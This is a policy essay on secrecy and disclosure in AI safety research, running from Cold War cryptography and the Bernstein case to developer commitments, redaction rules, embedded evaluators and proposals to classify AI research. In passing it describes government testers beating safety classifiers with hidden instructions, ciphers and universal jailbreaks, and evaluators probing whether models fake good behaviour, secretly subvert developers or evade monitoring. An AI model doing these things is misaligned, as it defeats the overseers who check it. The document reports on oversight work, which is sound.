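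Some researchers doubted that the arrangement would stay voluntary, partly because the NSA was also becoming involved in research funding, which could let it put pressure on researchers without giving orders. The agency had sought to fund computational mathematics proposals that researchers had sent to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian agency for basic research. In 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* described a committee's attempt to separate the funding of basic research from the handling of security concerns. The committee also distinguished sharply between informing the NSA of research and giving it a power of prior restraint. The agency would have to take legal action to stop a paper.

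The newspaper opposed the review. It argued that the atomic scientists had stopped publishing because war was approaching and the government had not yet seen the danger, and that cryptography involved no such urgency. The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA, which feared losing intelligence it was already collecting. But the agency also asked for an open-ended arrangement, whereas Breit had expected to publish the withheld papers eventually.

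In 1982 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the scheme was unlikely to suit most other security-related research, though the panel recommended considering it where the right conditions existed. Cryptography was unusual because one government agency had both a clear interest in the papers and enough experts to judge them. An AI paper may be relevant to hacking, biology and military planning at once, so a similar review would need several agencies to agree on what to cut.

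### Bernstein and the export rules

Export controls gave the government more power over cryptography than patent law did, because they applied whether or not the author wanted a patent. Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls over a short encryption program called Snuffle, which he wrote as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley.

Snuffle turned a one-way hash function into a method of encryption. A hash function converts data into an output of fixed length, and if it is one-way, nobody can feasibly recover the data from the output. American rules controlled the export of encryption but not of hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, since people could easily build encryption from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. The program took up fewer than four printed pages. It could not encrypt anything on its own, because he had left out the hash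 function.

Bernstein wanted to publish the program's source code, instructions in English and a paper on the method. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, after what McCullagh (2003) describes as three years of wrangling. That June the department said that the paper had never needed a licence, but it still required one for the code and the instructions.

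The export rules also treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export if foreigners could access it. Under the version in force from the end of 1996, people could freely export source code in a printed book but needed a licence to export the same text on a floppy disk.

In Bernstein's case, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had meanwhile moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and issued new rules. Patel struck those down too, in August 1997, but suspended the order while the government appealed, so the rules remained in force.

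On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. The majority found in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code is different because it can make a computer do something. The majority replied that expression does not lose its protection just because it also has a functional use.

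The judges then examined the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no more specific test limited them. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but a referred application had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges held that the government could not make scientists wait indefinitely for permission under such a vague standard.

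Some researchers and companies also appeared to censor themselves. Professor Peter Junger said under oath that the earlier rules had led him to withhold work. Vendors told the National Research Council for a 1996 study that they had good reason not to criticise the system publicly because they were at the mercy of the officials who ran it. AI developers who need government approval to release a model could have the same reason to keep quiet.

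The majority limited its ruling, writing "We do not hold that all software is expressive" and expressing no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. That omission matters for model weights, which people cannot simply read either. The government also did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, which was Judge Warren's reason for stopping *The Progressive* in 1979. The ruling therefore leaves open how a court would rule if the government made that argument and had evidence for it.

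Judge T. G. Nelson dissented because he thought most people export encryption code to use it and few to discuss it. In his view, the rules regulated a tool, and Bernstein could ask a court to protect his own academic work but not to strike down the rules for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who joined the majority, acknowledged that Nelson's view had some merit and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

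On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The best-known appeal ruling in the dispute is therefore not a binding precedent. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on publicly available source code, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

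Bernstein continued to object to the new rules, which still required people who posted encryption code online, but not those who printed it, to notify the Commerce Department and the NSA. In October 2002, a government lawyer told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). Patel ended the case in 2003, ruling that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury to sue over.

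The licence requirement for Snuffle lasted most of the 1990s, although every court that ruled on its merits found it unconstitutional. It ended because the government changed the rules. As in the *Progressive* case, officials gave up the restraint before a higher court had settled whether it was lawful. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, although that decision came from a trial court and concerned rules that no longer exist. In a separate case, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

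### Directive 189 and the H5N1 papers

National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, directed federal agencies to either classify the fundamental research they fund or leave it open. It allows no middle category of unclassified research that scientists may publish only in part or after a review. An official who considers a result too dangerous to publish has to make the case for classifying it. The directive does not protect companies that fund their own research, as AI developers generally do.

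In 2011 and 2012, a dispute over research on H5N1, a bird flu virus, showed how the middle course can work. A US advisory board first asked for cuts to papers on the virus, then changed its position and accepted publication. The restraint rested on the board's advice, so the reversal removed its main support. Cutting parts of a paper does less damage to science than suppressing it, because other researchers at least learn that the result exists. But if the cuts remove the methods, those researchers cannot repeat the work or find its mistakes. Readers of a heavily redacted system card would have the same problem.

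## 2023 to 2026: What developers promised to publish, and the exceptions

### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary promises to the Biden administration, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, they agreed to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to tell the public what the models could do.

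OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text of the eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they can do. They agreed to draw on outside experts and to look closely at help with weapons, at hacking, and at whether a model can copy itself. In the sixth, they promised to publish a report with each significant new public release. The report should include safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results.

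Under the sixth commitment, companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company decides what is responsible and does not have to say when it has left a result out. If a report has nothing on chemical weapons, a reader cannot tell whether the company withheld an alarming result or never ran the test.

The companies did not list government secrecy among the reasons for withholding results. They mentioned national security only as a subject of testing and a reason for it. They did promise to keep the weights of unreleased models secret, limiting access to people whose jobs required it.

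That September, a second group of companies signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which keeps the exception word for word but changes which models the promises cover. The July promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market, while the September ones covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best one, so a company well behind the leaders still had something to report. The September text also makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company could read that phrase to include a secrecy rule or a nondisclosure clause in a government contract, but the phrase was not added to the promise to publish.

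Both texts remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. Neither specifies whose regulations count.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the next round of commitments, from an international group of 16 organisations that included Mistral AI of France, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

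The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry this out, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to ...". It is unclear whether the phrase about disproportionate degree applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. If it applies to both, a company must weigh the public benefit before withholding anything. If it applies only to commercial information, a company may withhold anything that increases risk, however slightly, without weighing the benefit. Companies could then withhold much of what makes a safety report useful, such as a description of how testers got past a safeguard, because such details increase risk slightly.

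The Seoul text requires more than the White House one of companies that withhold information. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has them share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI and China for Zhipu.ai. Companies must also explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company could therefore keep the results of a government's tests private but would still have to disclose that the government ran them.

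Private sharing of this kind has improved safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The government testers got past the classifiers with hidden instructions and ciphers, and found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards on many topics. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

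### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Since February 2026 the policy has required a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's released models and some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their risks.

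Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact material before publication to meet legal obligations, such as export control regulations, "national security restrictions" and contracts with third parties. Anthropic may also redact to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. The list is open-ended, so it may redact for other reasons too. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief justification, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

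Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with the rest of the staff who hold regular clearance, which the company itself grants. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, also receive the report. Sharing it this widely makes it harder for a few executives to hide an embarrassing passage by calling it sensitive, though the policy doesn't set how long the full text must be kept. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

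Outside reviewers may see nearly as much. When Anthropic submits a report for external review under the policy, it removes only what it must to obey legal prohibitions or preserve its own legal rights. It says it would not redact material from the reviewers' copy merely because the material was sensitive or might leak. The reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic asks them to judge its reasoning and redactions, including whether anything missing from the public version matters to their disagreements with the report. They may not reveal confidential information, which includes "matters of national security", but Anthropic does not otherwise restrict what they publish.

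This review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic decides whether it has. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each make that finding. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, which gives some protection if management does not want a review.

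If Anthropic redacts a passage to protect a trade secret, a reviewer can read the passage and tell the public whether the redaction was reasonable. The exception for legal prohibitions limits this check, because the reviewer cannot read passages that the law forbids Anthropic to share.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise what it publishes about test results and safeguards, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety.

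### The disclosure laws

American states began turning such promises into legal duties in 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also assess the risk from models they use internally and send the state a summary every quarter.

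SB 53 lets a developer redact a document it publishes where necessary to protect "the national security of the United States", public safety, its trade secrets or its cybersecurity, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe each redaction's character and justification, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

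The developer, rather than a federal official, first decides what national security requires. The exception does not depend on formal classification, so a company could invoke it for its own unclassified test results. Developers must keep the redacted information, which limits abuse because investigators can later compare the public document with the original. The requirement to describe redactions is weaker, because a developer could argue that any detailed description would reveal the secret, and the public would have little basis for disagreeing.

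New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as a check on what they write about themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful these audits are will depend on how much the auditors are allowed to read.

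Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. The Code relies mainly on private reporting to the EU's AI Office. A signatory gives the office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and publishes a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with details that would undermine its safeguards.

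The European Code requires model reports to describe how developers use a model internally, including to build or test other models, and California's SB 53 requires developers to manage the risks of such use. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public. A company can therefore withhold a good deal from readers without relying on any exception.

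The table compares the exceptions and what a developer must do when it uses them.

| Text | What a developer may withhold | Must it mark and justify the gap? | What happens to the full information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Dangerous-capability results that are not "responsible to publicly disclose" | No | No duty to keep it; companies work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments |
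| Seoul commitments (2024) | Information that would "increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial matters | No | Companies share more detail with trusted actors, as appropriate |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Material covered by "national security restrictions", other legal limits, intellectual property, public safety or privacy | It must mark every redaction and aims to justify each briefly | At least 200 employees receive it; outside reviewers receive nearly all of it when a review takes place |
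| California's SB 53 | Material whose redaction protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", or is needed to comply with the law | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | The developer keeps it for five years |
| EU Code of Practice, public summaries | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The publication measure sets no such rule | The AI Office receives the model report |

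The White House and Seoul commitments do not mention government secrecy. They seem to have been written for a company that decides what is safe to publish and shares the rest with the government as a partner. They do not cover a government that wants to stop publication, and a company under such pressure could easily describe its silence as responsible or as a way to avoid increasing risk. Anthropic's policy and SB 53 do mention national security, and both require some indication that a passage is missing.

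These texts all predate or stand apart from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which introduced classified tests of models' cyber capabilities.

### The nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons are the one area where government secrecy already keeps test results out of a developer's safety reports. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) keeps the detailed results of its tests of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic publishes none of what the agency shares with it.

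Anthropic explained how a government takes part in assessing its models, and the detailed results stayed with that government. This is roughly what the Seoul commitments ask a company to do. But the commitments assume that the company has the sensitive details and shares them with officials, whereas here the officials had the details and shared a little with the company.

That reversal also weakens the rules on redaction. Anthropic promises to mark every passage it removes from a risk report, but it cannot remove results it never received. Its risk reports also don't have to cover nuclear weapons. The policy requires them to address at least the threats in its table of capability thresholds, which lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. A public report might therefore contain no mark showing that nuclear results are missing.

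SB 53 counts expert-level help with a nuclear weapon among the catastrophic risks that a developer's framework must address. A large developer must summarise its assessments of such risks when it releases a model, and would need one of the law's exceptions to leave out nuclear results. It is less clear whether a test that NNSA designed and ran counts as the developer's own assessment. If it does not, the developer may not have to publish a summary of it.

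Readers have to trust that NNSA ran a good test and that Anthropic acted on what it learned, and no independent evaluator has published a check on either. This arrangement does little harm as long as nuclear weapons are a small part of a model's risk and NNSA has more expertise than anyone else. It would do much more harm for hacking, where many outside experts could find errors in a test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

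In autumn 2026, the two best-known American developers gave outside testers much closer access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. In September, Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

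Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents independent evaluation as a partial substitute for publication. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and who understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour because it is being trained or tested.

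Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their publications, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, cautioned that a good evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Tests are hard to repeat when the evidence is confidential, since a second group would need the same access.

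Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, these assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). They can also talk to the researchers involved. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

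Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out much of what they will do. Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether a model could secretly work against its developers. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

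METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI had reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would test the monitors. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

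Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and describe how it limits the conclusions.

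The rule on conversations could still keep important facts out of a report. Employees often know about problems that nobody has written down, and a finding based on what they say would not reach readers unless the company confirmed it. But readers would at least learn that a confirmation was missing, which the White House commitments do not provide for.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that they do not fulfil a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 12 September Altman promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access, but the November agreements give each assessor only what a defined project needs. An evaluator who can browse internal systems is more likely to find a problem nobody anticipated than one given a fixed list of records.

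### What METR saw and readers did not

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how much the public loses when reports are redacted. In March 2026, METR examined a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, and Anthropic let it read the unredacted version. METR (2026) assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them, and tried to point out where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. For its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

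In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do much harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use, including automated checks after the fact and systems that block some actions before they happen.

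In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

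The public version left out some of the evidence for this judgment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the right conclusion about the overall risk but placed too much trust in the monitoring, one of the main reasons for that conclusion. That mistake would matter more with later models, because safety depends more on monitoring once models are no longer limited in what they can do.

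The reviewers could tell the public which way the missing evidence pointed, but readers had to take their word for it. Anthropic could have prevented even that, because the terms of this review, which predated the October arrangement, let the company veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

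On 5 November METR published two more documents, after much wider access than before, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. One way to cross the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy is to double the rate of AI progress, making two years' progress in one, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If models normally became nine times as powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, at double the rate they would become about 81 times as powerful in a year.

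In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

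The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a threshold the company had set for itself, and how unsure the company was about which side of the threshold it was on. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

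The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can remove from an evaluator's report even without a veto. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company gave a commercial reason for the redactions, which were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is also a safety argument of sorts, since faster progress elsewhere could leave everyone less time to prepare. Outsiders would find it hard to judge without seeing the redacted information.

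The redactions mattered because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to conclude from it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they could not see it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

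## 2024 and 2025: Proposals and scenarios for making AI research secret

By 2024 the leading AI companies had largely stopped publishing their technical advances, mainly to keep them from competitors. In 2024 and 2025 several people proposed that the US government make some of this work secret, or predicted that it would. Most wanted to keep the US ahead of China, while others wanted to stop anyone, including Americans, from building an AI system that nobody could control.

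The two aims require keeping different things secret. A government protecting a lead has to hide only what its rivals lack, and it can let its own companies use the hidden methods as fast as they like. A government trying to prevent a dangerous system has to keep the methods for building it from everyone, and may want to discourage the research altogether. A government that wants a lead also has a reason to hide test results showing that a model is close to something dangerous, since a rival might speed up in response, while people who hope to persuade governments to stop need those results to be public.

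### Keeping a lead over China

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo while working there, and the company had later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at all intellectual work, before the end of the decade. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans, would follow soon after and would be the most powerful weapon the United States had ever built.

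In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argued for protecting the weights of future models and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs that make better models possible. He considered protecting the breakthroughs more urgent, because stealing the weights of GPT-4 would not help China much, while researchers were already working out the methods for much stronger models. He predicted that American companies would leak the main methods to China within 12 to 24 months.

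He measured the value of these methods in terms of computing power. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about three. Two years of unshared progress would then be equivalent to having ten times as much computing power as a rival, and four years to having a hundred times as much. The advantage would be this large only if the rival discovered none of the methods itself.

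Aschenbrenner thought companies could start by copying quantitative trading firms, where employees could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. He guessed that only a few dozen people at each company need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works. But he thought companies would need the government's help to withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal their secrets, because the government can vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison. He wanted data centres to be disconnected from outside networks, staff to have security clearances and be constantly monitored, and researchers to work in the kind of sealed rooms that officials use for classified material. An outside tester would presumably need a clearance and access to one of those rooms.

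In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of AGI project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He thought the arrangement would probably resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than an outright takeover of the companies, and he expected companies to pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed. He said his main claim was about what would happen, but he also called the project the only sane option.

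In May 2026, Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the essay was more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, because looser export controls and commercial deals had run contrary to the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The first federal restrictions on frontier models came soon afterward.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It was the first official body to take up the idea. The recommendation covered funding, contracts and priority for supplies, but did not list any research to classify.

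Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, then spent a year studying how such a project might run. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and staff at the leading AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so the United States has no lead until it secures them. The Harrises want any national project to have new data centres designed for security from the start, and to work with intelligence agencies that disrupt similar projects abroad.

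The Harrises blacked out parts of their own report and randomised the length of the gaps so that readers could not guess the missing words. The published report explains why the project needs secrecy, but one gap falls in the passage about the capabilities the project should develop first, which they say would let the United States "stabilize the geostrategic environment".

According to the report, company secrecy already kept the government uninformed. One former researcher told the Harrises that companies tried to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials. The Harrises thought Chinese spies might at times know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government did.

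AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) proposes a milder remedy for the same problem. Companies, it reports, keep their most capable models internal for months, out of sight of the public, policymakers and auditors. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had an unreleased model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article recommends that companies tell the government more about such models and strengthen their security with its help. It suggests security clearances for key staff at some companies but does not propose a national project. These measures would keep technical secrets from rivals and give officials more information, though the public might gain little.

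### What the White House reportedly said about physics

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm, met senior officials in President Biden's White House in May 2024. They objected that rules on AI models would amount to restricting mathematics. Two months later, they gave what they called a "verbatim" account of the reply. According to Fortune (2024), they said an official had told them that the government classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research "vanished", and that the government was capable of doing it again.

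Andreessen and Horowitz worded the story differently in later accounts. In January 2025 Andreessen told the New York Times that he had asked how the government could control open-source AI, which anyone can download. According to the extract in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, officials answered that they had classified areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for "math or A.I." if they needed to. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz remembered a shorter exchange in which the official said "Yes, we can do that" and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s.

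Someone probably did make the comparison, since it appears in every version. But all the versions describe a power the official thought the government had, not a decision to use it. The two men were also not neutral witnesses, since their firm invests in AI start-ups and Andreessen said the meetings were a key reason for endorsing Donald Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

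Sam Altman of OpenAI disputed Andreessen's separate claim that officials wanted only two or three large companies to build AI, under government control. Altman replied, "I don't think it's true", and said that nobody had proposed anything like it in OpenAI's own meetings with the administration and other companies. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports no comment from Altman on the remark about physics. The administration's public policy favored disclosure over secrecy, since its voluntary commitments of 2023 had asked companies to publish more about their models.

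If Andreessen and Horowitz remember the official's account correctly, he exaggerated the history. The Atomic Energy Acts left most of physics open, and the secret research continued in government laboratories. Horowitz has speculated that classified discoveries might explain why fundamental physics has made so little progress since the 1940s, but he offered no example and said he did not know what the government had classified.

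### Stopping anyone from building dangerous systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants some AI research kept secret for a different reason. It thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, whoever built it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) sets out MIRI's preferred course, in which governments build the ability to halt frontier AI development worldwide and then use it.

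Governments would enforce the halt mainly through computer chips. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers and are hard to hide in large numbers. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and if they improve enough, someone could train a dangerous model on hardware that no inspector is watching. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest that governments and developers "may need to restrict what information can be published", especially the riskiest algorithmic secrets.

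MIRI's paper lists about 400 research questions and does not draft a law. It names the born-secret rule, the Invention Secrecy Act, export controls and prior restraint only as precedents to study. Some of the questions are about how to discourage research into more efficient algorithms and into distributed training, which spreads the work over computers in many places. For MIRI's purposes, the worst paper to publish would be one that let a small group do what previously took a giant data centre. Aschenbrenner would keep that paper from China but let American companies use it.

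Barnett and Scher think a US national project would carry a high risk of losing control of AI, of war, and of leaving the world stuck under a bad regime, but a low risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders. They disagree with Aschenbrenner partly because a halt needs some openness between rivals. China would not stop its own research because of an American promise it could not check. MIRI's plan would combine secrecy about research methods with inspections of data centres. Barnett and Scher even ask whether strong security at AI companies could do harm by making it harder for other countries to see what is happening.

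Secrecy would also have to last much longer under MIRI's plan. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of a year or two during the critical period. Barnett and Scher say that a halt might need to last decades or even centuries. The nuclear record is discouraging, because secrecy over basic discoveries mostly just delayed their rediscovery. A halt on the research itself would slow rediscovery, but only if nearly every country enforced it.

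All these proposals concerned the US government. No other government seems to have publicly proposed classifying private AI research in general. In 2020, China took the narrower step of adding a few AI techniques, including algorithms that personalise recommendations, to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The European Union's Code of Practice keeps some details private but does not make them state secrets.

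### Nobody can recall a published method

The best argument for secrecy is that publication is permanent. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but not a method that thousands of people have read or weights that they have downloaded. A government that keeps a harmless method secret can release it the next year, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. A published method can also become more dangerous as chips get cheaper and more people can afford to use it.

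Judge Warren relied on the same asymmetry in the *Progressive* case. With AI, though, keeping a method secret may also do permanent harm. If a secret project built a very capable model with a hidden flaw that an outside researcher would have spotted, publishing the details afterwards would not undo the damage.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than others. A technique that makes training ten times cheaper helps anyone who wants to build a dangerous model, and outsiders can check a company's safety claims without knowing most of the technique's details. A test showing that a model deceives its overseers gives a rival little help and gives other researchers a reason to look for the same fault. Hard cases, such as papers on monitoring, fall between these two examples.

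### Fewer people to check the models

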